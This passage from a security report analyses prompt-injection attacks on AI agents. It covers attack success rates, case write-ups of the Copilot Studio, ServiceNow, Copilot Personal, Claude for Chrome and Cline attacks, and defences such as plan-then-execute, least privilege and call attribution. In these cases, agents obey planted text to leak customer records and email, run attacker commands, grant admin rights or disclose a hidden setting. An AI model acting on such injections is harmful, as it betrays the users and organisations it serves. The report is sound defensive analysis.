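PIMiner's results on Claude Sonnet 4.5 show this effect. It succeeded in 28.6% of the IPIArena cases on the first attempt. Ten independent attempts at that rate would have raised this to 97%, but it reached only 42.9%, even though the attacker could learn from each failure. On GPT-5, TAP's two versions had nearly the same average success, but the version for an unknown task spread its successes over more pairs. Over four separate searches, it succeeded at least once on 30% of the pairs, compared with about 14% for the other version.

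An attacker who learns from earlier tries can also make later ones more likely to succeed. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li let attacker models see a defender's replies and change their approach over 15 rounds. The defender kept no memory between rounds. Across 21 scenarios, the success rate was 0 to 1% on the first round and 8.3 to 19.0% over all 15.

Some of that increase may come from repetition alone, since an attack with a 1% chance of success has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent tries. A comparison with 15 attempts made without feedback would show how much learning from feedback added. Jain and colleagues also found large differences between scenarios. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 8.3% of the time overall, but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 7% for attacks on GPT-5.4. Three attacker models together found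 up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so a test with a single attacker model can miss many weaknesses.

Probes should count towards the number of attempts too. Suppose mapping a system takes nine queries, about the average for MASLeak, and the informed attacker then makes ten injection attempts. A fair comparison gives the uninformed attacker 19 attempts. If each has an independent 5% chance of success, the uninformed attacker has a 62% chance of succeeding at least once. To match this in ten attempts, the informed attacker needs a 9.3% chance on each, so the map has to nearly double the success rate per attempt to make up for the nine queries used to build it. The calculation changes if an attacker can use one map against many victims, or can probe freely but plant text only once.

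### The laboratories' own figures

AI companies publish some injection results in system cards, the test reports that accompany new models. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic measures how often an attacker can get the model to follow an injected instruction when coding, using tools, browsing and operating a computer through its screen. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark. The tests include a safeguard that can pass a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the results apply to the product with its safeguards rather than Fable 5.1 alone. Anthropic has since released a newer version, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

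Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5, a model from the previous generation, had the best result to date on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's report, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive injection attacks on coding agents, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario.

The 0.41% means very different things depending on what it counts. If it is the share of single attempts that succeeded, at least one of 200 independent attempts would succeed 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, all 200 attempts failed in more than 99% of scenarios. Two models' figures are comparable only if they count the same thing.

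Such comparisons are often impossible. VentureBeat compared three developers in March 2026 and found that only one published injection success rates for different numbers of attempts, from 1 to 200. It also cited an outside test in which the success rate of jailbreaks on GPT-5.2 rose from a baseline of 4.3% to 78.5% in multi-turn conversations. Jailbreaks and injections are different attacks, but in either case an operator who sees only a single-attempt figure could underestimate a persistent attacker.

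## What has been found in deployed products

Five reports from 2025 and 2026 describe security researchers doing something close to working out the design of a real product and then attacking it. They used accounts, copies or test systems under their own control. A sixth case, the attack on the coding tool Cline in February 2026, had real victims.

### Four emails to a Copilot Studio agent

Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets companies build agents by writing instructions in plain English. In October 2024, Microsoft released a video about an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built to handle customers' requests. The agent read an inbox, looked up the customer's history and emailed the right consultant. The security company Zenity Labs built a simplified copy of it, and *AgentFlayer*, the company's two-part report from 2025, describes an attack on that copy.

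The copied agent could read a file showing which employee looked after each customer, fetch customer records from Salesforce and send email. Someone writing to the inbox could see none of this. The researchers' first email got the agent to reply with the names of its knowledge sources. The second got it to list its tools, including an internal search tool that Copilot Studio adds automatically. The third used the file's name to obtain its contents, and the fourth used what they had learned about the tools to obtain customer records, without any employee having to click on anything.

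An attacker who plants text for an agent to read usually doesn't see the agent's output. In this case, the agent emailed its answers back, so the attacker could both probe it and inject instructions through one inbox. The injection also didn't have to pass from one agent to another, because a single agent read the email, fetched the data and sent it out.

Zenity Labs describes the result as the loss of the company's entire customer database, but the reply contained only dozens of records, as many as fitted into one email. The researchers had built the agent, so they could confirm that the names they recovered were real. They did not attack McKinsey's own agent or test whether the last two emails would have worked without the names. A request that described the file instead of naming it might have been enough. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection*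 (2025) called the findings sobering, although its writer is generally suspicious of overhyped security research.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical, issued a fix two months after the report and paid Zenity $8,000. The fix appeared to be mainly a classifier that blocks injections. It stopped the original emails, but Zenity expected differently worded ones to get through. Another security company, Tenable (2025), built a Copilot Studio agent with restrictive instructions and described in December 2025 how a simple injection made the agent leak data.

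### ServiceNow agents that recruit one another

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support tickets and other internal work. Its Now Assist agents can call on each other even if nobody has put them in the same workflow. By default, agents published to the same chat channel join one team and can discover each other. If an agent can't complete a task, an orchestrator searches the team for one that can.

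Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni gave an administrator two of ServiceNow's standard agents. One read and categorised tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. He then used an account that could create tickets but not read other people's. He wrote instructions in a ticket's description to copy a restricted ticket's contents into his own ticket.

When the administrator used the first agent on that ticket, the agent followed the instructions. The orchestrator found the second agent, which used the administrator's privileges to copy the text into Costello's own ticket, where he could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, he got agents to give an account administrator rights and, where outgoing email was available, to send data outside the company.

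The low-privileged user could not see which agents the administrator had, but did not need to. The injection told the first agent to look for help if it needed any, and the orchestrator chose the helper. The attacker therefore did not have to map a route to a powerful agent, which the TOMA experiments required, and hiding the topology would have offered little protection. The attacker did need the restricted ticket's number, but the two tickets in the example had consecutive numbers, which are easy to guess.

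Costello chose the agents himself, and the attack works only if their tools can run without a person's approval, so the test doesn't show how many companies were exposed. AppOmni also sells a product to detect such attacks. ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended and changed only its documentation. According to The Hacker News (2025), Costello agreed that it was "expected behavior" but found it alarming for that reason. MIT's AI Agent Index lists the finding as risk research, not as an incident.

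### A coding assistant that gave attackers feedback

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that IBM researchers ran on two proprietary products in 2025. One product helped developers fix bugs reported as "issues" on GitHub, a site for sharing code. When a repository's owner tagged an issue, one or more agents looked for the fault in a copy of the code. A judge then chose one of their answers by majority vote or with a language model. If the owner wanted a fix, other agents wrote versions of it and a second judge picked one. The result appeared as a comment or a proposed change to the code.

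Anyone who can open an issue can supply text to the first agents, but that text affects the fix only if it passes the first judge, influences the editing agents and passes the second judge. False error reports were effective. When a report conflicted with the code, the assistant often treated the report as correct. The researchers could get it to change its working copy to match the report, which then influenced the repair it recommended.

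The researchers did more damage through the assistant's command-line tool. The tool accepted only commands on a list, but some of those could start other programs. The researchers used them to run their own code on the server and connect the server to a machine they controlled. Through that connection, they could reach cloud storage that held copies of other repositories using the assistant.

The assistant posted detailed comments even when an injection failed, which helped attackers. It was also publicly available, so an attacker could practise on their own repository before targeting someone else's.

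But the researchers did not have to rely on this feedback, because the owner gave them the application's code and a diagram of its infrastructure. They say this sped up the work. They report that an outsider could compromise a repository with black-box access alone, and argue that a determined attacker could infer much of what the code had shown them. That is plausible, but they don't give the number of attempts and did not have a second team try without the code.

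Exploiting the second product, a platform for building agents, required even less inference about its design. It let users run Python on its servers, and a debugging page ran their code without involving a language model.

Eykholt and colleagues disclosed the flaws to the owners but do not list the fixes that followed. The GitHub assistant's developers had assumed that an owner who tags an issue consents to everything the agent does next. But the owner could not meaningfully consent, because the displayed issue did not always show all the text the agent would read.

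### What Copilot disclosed while refusing

The clearest case of black-box inference is Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), an attack on Microsoft Copilot Personal. A link could open Copilot with a question already in the text box, but the user still had to press Enter. Adding an undocumented setting to the link submitted the question as soon as the page loaded.

The researchers began by asking Copilot how to run a prompt without the user doing anything. Copilot said this was impossible and explained why. They used each explanation to ask another question, such as how links are structured or what happens when a page opens with text already entered. Copilot eventually named a hidden setting that would run the prompt, while listing the protections that supposedly disabled it. The researchers built a link with that setting, and the prompt ran automatically.

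In the earlier example of the shop's refund limit, each refusal gave a customer one yes-or-no answer. Copilot's refusals disclosed far more because they included technical reasons. Its description of the protections was wrong, so its account was a useful lead that the researchers had to test before relying on it. They did not establish how Copilot came to mention the setting. The setting may have been in the model's context or training data, or it may have been a correct guess, since its name is an ordinary software term.

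When a victim clicked the link, the attacker's text reached Copilot as if the victim had typed it, in a session already signed in to the victim's accounts. Copilot searched the connected email, put what it found into a web address and opened that address, which sent the data to the researchers' server. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password. The same method could reach files, calendars and earlier chats. In a separate attack, a web page that the user asked Copilot to summarise added instructions to Copilot's permanent memory, where they would affect later conversations until the user deleted them.

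Varonis says it reported the attack to Microsoft in December 2025, while Techzine says November. According to Techzine, Microsoft stopped links from filling in the text box in February 2026 and released more extensive fixes in August. Varonis saw no evidence that criminals had used the attack.

### Reading the design in an installed extension

An attacker who can install a product may be able to read its code instead of inferring its design from its answers. Part of Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, runs on the user's computer, where anyone can read that part of the code. In its May 2026 report on a flaw called ClaudeBleed, the security company LayerX pointed to a setting in the extension's manifest, the file that declares what the extension can do and what may communicate with it. The extension accepted messages from the claude.ai website without checking which script had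 sent them, so another extension could run a script on that site and send Claude any prompt.

Anthropic then restricted outside callers to nine fixed tasks. In July, The Hacker News (2026) reported that researchers at Manifold Security could still start those tasks. The extension waited for a click on a particular button but didn't check that a person had made it, so a script could fake the click. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, calendar, or latest Google document and its comments.

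Both the list of tasks and the missing check were visible in the installed code. The Hacker News confirmed the flaw by unpacking the current version of the extension and going through all 90 of its JavaScript bundles. Nobody had to extract anything from the model. The attack worked the same way whether the extension used Opus, Sonnet or Fable.

This attack is more limited than ClaudeBleed because the attacker can choose a task but can't write its instructions. Manifold classifies it as indirect prompt injection, although Anthropic wrote the text that Claude follows and the attacker fakes only the click. The victim must also have installed a malicious extension. By default, the user had to approve the task, but it ran immediately for anyone who had turned approval off. The Hacker News describes Claude reading the data but not how the attacker would receive it.

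Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed. The code was unchanged eight versions later, and there was still no patch on 14 July. Other products have similar weaknesses. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how malicious extensions could manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude's.

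### The attack on Cline

Cline's developers used an agent based on Claude Code to sort new issues in their GitHub repository. As Willison (2026) explains, the agent ran whenever anyone opened an issue, received the issue's title in its prompt and could run shell commands. A stranger could therefore write a title that made the agent run a command of their choice.

Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes the rest of the attack. The injection led to cache poisoning, which means tampering with files that one automated job saves for another, and this exposed poorly protected credentials. With a stolen publishing token, the attacker released an unauthorised version of Cline on 17 February. It installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, on the computers of people who updated. The injection had to influence only one agent, and the later steps relied on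 ordinary build software.

SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says the release was live for about eight hours before it was deprecated. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) bases the figure in its title on about 4,000 downloads. The number of affected machines may be lower, since one machine can download a package more than once.

Cline's attacker had much less to work out than the attacker of the fictional travel agent Varda, who had to infer Varda's payment rule from its refusals. GitHub stores the instructions for such automated jobs in the repository, and Cline's is public. The security researcher Adnan Khan had already found the flaw, reported it to Cline on 1 January and published it on 9 February. In a statement listed by the AI Incident Database, Khan says he tested it on a mirror of Cline's repository, not the original.

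An investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concluded that the attacker reused Khan's proof of concept, having found it before Khan published it. The attacker may therefore have needed no probes. Cline had known about the flaw for almost seven weeks when the malicious release appeared.

### What the figures on criminal use count

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (July 2026) found that detections of "longer malicious payloads" rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, and approached 1% of the prompts that the company observed in May. If the rise refers to their share of prompts, that share was about 0.2% in March.

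A detection in this count is a long text that Check Point's system flagged as malicious. The company infers that many of these texts were indirect injections, because attacks through documents and agents tend to be longer. It stated this inference more firmly as it publicised it. In a press release, Check Point calls the increase "consistent with" indirect injection becoming routine, while Check Point's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* has the headline "Indirect Prompt Injections Rose Fivefold In 3 Months".

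The figure counts detections, not successful attacks, separate attackers or victims. A company testing its own agent with 500 long injections could add 500 detections, and so could one criminal sending the same text 500 times. A more sensitive detector or a change in the customers that Check Point monitors could also raise the total.

In a study reported in April 2026, Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month, for common injection phrases. It then used its Gemini model to check whether the text looked out of place, and people reviewed the results. Many of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection. Most of the real injections were pranks, attempts to influence AI summaries or search rankings, or efforts to keep agents away. A small number were meant to steal data or delete files, but these were mostly crude and looked like experiments.

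Google found 32% more cases in its malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025, but gave no absolute numbers. Each case is text found on a web page, whether or not any agent read it. The search excluded most social media and could not cover private emails or support tickets. It looked for well-known phrases, so it would tend to miss an injection written for one particular agent. The results are therefore good evidence that crude injections are common on the web, but weak evidence about attacks that depend on a product's design.

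The security company Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several websites and took this as a sign of organised tools, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. The reuse of templates also suggests that the attackers were not tailoring them to a particular agent.

Criminals are also trading prompt injection tools. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements for them on closed forums, including plans to put injections in calendar invitations. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, reports that sellers offer them by subscription. These advertisements show that sellers expect buyers, but they don't show that the tools work. A May 2026 bulletin from Check Point Research gives firmer evidence of use, reporting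 phishing emails with hidden text meant to mislead AI email filters. Criminals can try this without knowing how a particular filter works.

### How much probing the attacks needed

| Case | Source of the attacker's knowledge | Probing reported |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio | The agent's replies | Two emails |
| ServiceNow | Costello's own setup; the orchestrator found the second agent | None |
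| GitHub assistant | Code and a diagram from the owner, plus feedback from the assistant | Not counted |
| Copilot Personal | Explanations in Copilot's refusals | Several exchanges |
| Claude for Chrome | Code on the user's computer | None |
| Cline | A public repository and another researcher's proof of concept | Possibly none |

Only the two Copilot attacks relied on questioning the agent, and inference was clearly decisive only in CoSnitch, because without the hidden setting the victim would have had to submit the attacker's prompt by hand. No one in the six cases used the public interface to reconstruct a multi-agent topology, which is what MASLeak does.

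These six cases are not a representative sample. Researchers often study products they can install or copy, and they publish their successes. Criminals rarely explain how they prepared, and an operator who investigates an attack may not connect it with questions a customer asked weeks earlier. The cases therefore can't show how often criminals probe, but they show that serious attacks are possible with little or no probing.

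An assessor should therefore begin with public sources, such as documentation, code repositories, published prompts and any software that customers install, and credit probing only with what these don't contain. Even the prompt that JustAsk extracted from Claude Code's exploring sub-agent was available in the installed package. Limiting how many questions a customer can ask would have done little in these cases, since the attack on the Copilot Studio agent took only four emails, two of them to learn its design.

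## Designing an agent that stays safe when its design is known

An attacker who can learn an agent's design from a public repository or a few emails probably will eventually, so the owner has to consider what the attacker could do with it. Cryptographers have faced the same question since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system, as long as the key is secret. An army can change a key in a day, but it can't quickly replace a system that everyone has learned to use.

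### What has to stay secret

An owner who follows Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that the attacker knows the agent's system prompt, tool schemas, topology, control flow and defences, but not its keys. These keys are passwords, access tokens and signing keys, and they belong in ordinary code outside the model's context, because a model can repeat anything in its context.

Varda, the fictional travel agent, issued a ticket to a customer who had copied the format of a payment record. Suppose the payments service added a code to each record, calculated from the record's contents and a secret key, and the flights service checked it. A customer who knew the exact format and how the code was calculated couldn't produce a valid code without the key. The record would also have to identify the booking and work only once, or the customer could reuse a genuine record from an earlier trip.

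Hiding the design still hinders attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time with a hidden, harmless request in place of the user's. If both runs produce the same tool call, the call probably came from the retrieved text. Attacks succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and in 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

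Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, found that four Gemini models each resisted every attack in more scenarios when their reasoning was hidden from the attacker. The increase ranged from 2 to 12 percentage points.

Secrecy also has trade value, because the defences against extraction described earlier make a service more expensive to copy.

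### Attacks adapted to the defence

MELON was one of 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked. Most of the papers proposing these defences had reported near-zero success rates for attacks, usually after testing a fixed set. Nasr and colleagues revised their attacks for each defence, using the results of earlier attempts and plenty of computing power, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. In one subset of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 entrants in a public competition collectively succeeded every time.

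All 12 defences depended on how a model reacted to the text, and none set the agent's permitted actions in ordinary code. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers of code-based defences had still tested them mostly against fixed attacks.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since tested ten defences of both kinds. The attacker plants an injection, sees only how often it succeeds, and has a language model revise it over six rounds. The table shows results for four defences on GPT-4o-mini.

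| Defence | How it works | Success of a fixed attack | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters retrieved text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filters retrieved text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filters retrieved text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts tool calls, with a model as one of the judges | 2.6% | 6.4% |

This attacker knew only the general types of defence in use, not which one the agent had, so an attacker who knew the design might do better.

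Attacks also succeeded more often when the user's request left more open. Ma and colleagues sorted requests into those that specify everything, those that leave a detail to a document ("pay the bill in this file"), and those that leave the action itself to a document ("do the tasks on my to-do list"). With PIGuard, adapted attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases for fully specified requests and 54.2% for open-ended ones. An injection in a to-do list can look like any other item, so a filter that searches for suspicious instructions has little to detect.

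Defences differ most in what they depend on. A check in a payment service works whatever the model does, while a filter has to detect the attack.

### Services that check every request themselves

A service can verify each consequential argument in a request before it acts. A refund service, for example, can check that the order belongs to the customer's account, that the customer paid for it, and that the amount is within the limit. Security engineers call such a check a reference monitor. Narisetty and colleagues list its three classic requirements: every request must pass through it, it must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough to verify.

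These checks stop any attack that needs a service to accept a false claim, even if the attacker controls every word the model writes. In the tests of ToolSiphon, a check of the customer's account blocked access to every record above the customer's membership tier. The checks make the agent only slightly less useful, because an honest customer doesn't need a refund on someone else's order.

A mail service can't check whether the user wanted to send a particular message. If an injection makes an agent send a file from the user's account, the credentials are valid and the address exists, so the service sends it. Stopping that attack requires comparing the action with the user's request.

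### Permissions limited to the task

An agent that summarises an inbox doesn't need permission to send mail. Under the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder described in 1975, a program gets only the permissions its task requires. Progent applies this to agents by having a language model write rules for the user's request and ordinary code check each tool call against them. One rule might let the agent send messages to only a single address.

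Progent's developers reported that it cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% in the AgentDojo test environment. When Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. Their attack adapted to Progent did no better, at 2.6%, but they tried only one handwritten attack template, so this is weak evidence of how Progent would perform against a determined attacker. On GPT-4o-mini, Ma and colleagues' attacks succeeded in 7.7% of cases against Progent, compared with 52.4% without a defence. With Progent, the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell by at most 7 percentage points.

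Code enforces the rules, but a language model writes and updates them, so a bad rule can let an attack through. A permitted tool may also be all the attacker needs. According to Poireault, the security researcher Ariel Fogel warned that lists of approved commands have sometimes made attacks easier because they already included the commands the attacker wanted. ROPE, another defence that Ma and colleagues tested, partly addresses this problem by tracing where values come from. It accepts a sensitive argument, such as a payment's recipient, only if the value came from the user.

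Owners can also limit which permissions an agent has at the same time. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Meta's "Rule of Two" allows an agent at most two of these in a session without human approval. Fogel considers both ideas useful for limiting damage but notes that some attacks need only two of the three.

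### Planning before the agent reads

If an agent makes its plan before reading untrusted text and can't revise it afterwards, an injection in that text can't change the plan. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea. It describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

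| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through tool results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Change the contents of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
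| Dual model | A model without tools reads untrusted text, and the planner handles the results as named variables it can't open | Falsify a variable |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program that calls tools and models without tools | Falsify values in the program |
| Context minimisation | The harness deletes the user's text before the model writes its reply | Influence the first action but not the reply |

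CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the fifth pattern. Suppose a user asks an agent to email today's schedule to their boss. The planner writes a program that reads the calendar, uses a model without tools to format the entries, and emails the result to the boss's address. An injection in a calendar entry can change the email's text, but it can't change the address or add a second email. CaMeL also tags each value with its source and permitted readers, and checks the tags before each tool call.

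No attack on CaMeL succeeded in its developers' tests or in those of He and colleagues, but estimates of its effect on performance vary. Narisetty and colleagues cite the developers' figures for OpenAI's o3 model, which completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it, and used nearly three times as many tokens with CaMeL. He and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed from 57.6% to 38.0% when there were no attacks, and increased the average time per task from 11 to 165 seconds under attack. The choice of model probably explains much of the difference, because the planner has to write a correct program without seeing any of the data.

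A fixed plan doesn't protect the data that passes through it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses this formally and finds that an injection can't add calls to such a plan but can make an answer wrong. It also identifies a leak that simple tags miss. Suppose the plan sends a supplier one of two fixed messages, depending on a model's answer to a question about the user's private notes. Neither message quotes the notes, so both have clean tags. But an injection can make the answer depend on a secret in the notes, so the supplier can infer the secret from which message arrives. To prevent this, the tags must track the program's conditions as well as its data.

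The same weakness matters more for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planner write out every step and alternative before seeing the screen. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker couldn't add actions to a plan, but could influence which branch the agent took. For example, an agent whose plan included clicking a cookie notice could instead click an advertisement that looked like one.

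In multi-agent systems, fixing the plan stops a coordinator from passing on instructions that one of its agents has picked up. *Kaer* (2026) compares several systems and finds that coordinators that adapted to every reply completed more tasks but were the least secure. The paper's own system was the most secure on all three models. It completed 8 of 14 tasks on two of the models, and typically failed when the agent had to discover something along the way, such as where the data was. Owners can also check a plan before running it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) tests CaMeL's programs against formal security rules and, if a program breaks one, returns the counterexample to the planner.

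### Testing what caused a tool call

Some defences let the agent read and plan freely but check each tool call for signs that retrieved text caused it. AttriGuard, from He and colleagues, asks whether the agent would still make a call if the retrieved text had less power to persuade it. The ideal measure compares two probabilities:

control effect = log p(call | original text) − log p(call | weakened text)

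If an agent would make a transfer with probability 0.80 after reading the original page and 0.01 after reading the weakened version, the control effect is log 80, or about 4.4. A value near zero suggests that the call came from the user's request. Commercial models usually don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard runs the model again and looks for an equivalent call:

1. A second model rewrites the retrieved text. It turns structured data into plain sentences and commands into descriptions, so an order to pay an invoice becomes a statement that the text calls for payment. At the strictest setting, it also weakens the reasons that the text gives for an action.
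2. The agent's model receives the same history of actions with the rewritten text and chooses its next call again.
3. The harness runs the original call if the second run produces the same one. If only the arguments differ, another model judges whether the call still fits the user's request. Otherwise the harness blocks it.

No fixed attack succeeded against AttriGuard on the AgentDojo benchmark. He and colleagues then tested it on 61 cases with adapted attacks, giving an attacker with full knowledge of the defence up to 200 attempts per case. These attacks succeeded in 4 cases (6.6%) on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6 (9.8%) on Llama 3.3 70B. On Gemini, the same method succeeded in 30% of cases against PromptArmor, a filter, and 82% against MELON.

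All the successful attacks on AttriGuard tried to get the agent to visit a particular website. An agent might do this to help with the user's task, so the call passed the second run. The test had only 61 cases, so the true success rate on Gemini could be anywhere from about 3% to 16%. The AttriGuard paper also excludes requests that leave the action entirely to a document.

AttriGuard interferes with an agent's work less than CaMeL does. It roughly tripled the average time per task, to between 32 and 41 seconds. Without attacks, task completion fell from 59.8% to 54.3% on Llama and rose from 57.6% to 67.4% on Gemini. But these figures come from a milder setting than the one used against the adapted attacks, so they don't measure how the stricter setting affects speed and task completion. On GPT-4.1-mini, the stricter setting lowered completion by a further 3 points.

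*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a separate model check each tool call without seeing the raw retrieved text. The checker receives the system prompt, the user's request, the proposed call and a short history of earlier calls. It checks whether the agent's role permits the tool, whether the call serves the user's goal, and whether the arguments match what the user specified. If a call fails, the checker returns the reason and the agent gets one chance to correct the call.

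Ying and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 0.65% with their defence, AgentVisor. The average is less informative than it looks for indirect injection, because six of the seven indirect attacks they tested succeeded in under 4% of cases on GPT-4o even without a defence. The seventh is better evidence, because AgentVisor cut its success rate from 45.1% to 0.7%. AgentVisor increased response times by about 40% in ordinary use, but GPT-4o completed 85% of AgentDojo tasks with or without it.

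An attacker who knows the design might exploit two of its features. The harness runs the corrected call without checking it again, and the history contains short summaries of what tools returned, which might carry the attacker's words to the checker. Ying and colleagues tested adapted attacks, but only handwritten ones that told the checker to ignore its rules. An automated search like He and colleagues' would be a harder test.

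### Trained models and filters

Developers also train models to ignore instructions in retrieved text. This adds no step when the agent runs, and it protects against injections that only change an answer, which permissions can't stop. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well this training worked as of late 2026. They ran each model through 100 scenarios, with up to 320 attempts per scenario to induce a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task.

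| Model | Scenarios resisted after 150 attempts | After all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Newer Gemini models resisted much better, but their resistance also depended on which model wrote the attacks. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario when Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the attacks and had 150 attempts, but in 87% when Argon itself wrote them. A model that passes today may therefore fail against later attackers. The researchers had turned off Google's other defences. A model might also refuse a harmful call that it would accept in a harmless form. The researchers conclude that owners shouldn't rely on training alone.

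Results for trained models also vary with the test. About 2% of fixed attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injection. Adapted attacks succeeded 96% of the time in Nasr and colleagues' test and 25% of the time in He and colleagues' test. An assessor who reads that a defence survived "adaptive attacks" should find out how many attempts the attacker had and what feedback it received.

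Filters are the weakest of these measures because they have to recognise the attack in the text, a limitation shared by T-Guard's check of web pages. Nasr and colleagues got past three of four filters in over 90% of cases and past the fourth, PIGuard, in 71%. Filters can also interfere with ordinary tasks. In Ma and colleagues' tests, PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the completion of these tasks by a quarter to a half because they removed text the agent needed. A filter that interferes less can still be worth having, since it stops crude attacks like most of those Google found on the web.

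### A worked assessment

Consider an agent that reads a user's email, searches the user's files and sends messages. It has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. The owner proposes the following design:

- A planner sees the user's request and writes a fixed plan, and a model without tools reads the emails and files.
- The harness runs only the calls in the plan. It takes recipients from the user's request or contact list, and tags each piece of text with the people who may read it.
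- The app that displays answers doesn't load images or open links by itself.

The assessor assumes the attacker knows all of this, including the prompts and the rules, but doesn't have the user's password or access tokens.

The assessor first lists every place where an outsider's words can enter, including an email's body, subject, sender name and attachments, as well as shared files and file names. The list also includes text that the user pastes into a request, because the planner will treat it as the user's own words. The assessor then lists the actions that can do harm, such as sending a message. Displaying an answer can also do harm, because an image address in the answer can carry private data to the attacker's server if the app loads the image. Searching files does no harm alone, but it gives the agent private data that the other actions could leak.

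Each combination of an entry point and a harmful action is a path to trace. The table gives the main ones.

| User's request | What an injection tries to do | Check that stops it | Evidence for a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise today's email | Send a message that nobody asked for | The harness refuses calls outside the plan | The mail service's log shows no message |
| Send my schedule to my boss | Change the recipient | The harness takes the address from the contact list | Every message in the log has the boss's address |
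| Answer the supplier's questions about our contract | Add text from another private file | The harness checks who may read each piece of text | The harness refuses any message that draws on a file closed to the supplier |
| Send this month's invoices to accounts | Add other files | A separate model call reads each file and can answer only yes or no | An injected file changes only its own answer |
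| Summarise a shared file | Put private data in an image address | The app loads no outside images | The assessor's test server receives no request |
| Do what this email asks | Choose any action | The user approves each message after seeing its recipient and full contents | The log shows no message before approval |

The path to the supplier is the hardest to secure, because the supplier may be the attacker. The user wants to send the supplier a message, so checking the tool and the recipient won't stop a leak. Only the tags can stop it, and they have to cover summaries and paraphrases as well as exact copies. If the agent uses a secret to choose between two replies, the chosen reply also needs the secret's tag, because the supplier could learn the secret from which reply arrives.

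If the mail program adds every sender to the user's contact list, an attacker can get onto it by sending an email under the boss's name. The assessor should send such an email as a separate test and confirm that the harness asks the user which address to use.

The checks in ordinary code are the easiest to test, because they don't depend on why the model asked for a call. The assessor can replace the model with a short script that requests every forbidden action, such as sending a message to an unknown address or a reply containing a closed file. The harness fails the test if it allows even one, however rarely a real model would request it. The assessor should also read the code to confirm that no message can reach the mail service without passing these checks.

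The next test runs adapted attacks against the real model. The attacker gets the full design and can revise the text after seeing the result of each attempt. Each test also needs a comparison run with the relevant check switched off. If the attack fails there too, the result is not evidence that the check works, because the agent may never have opened the email.

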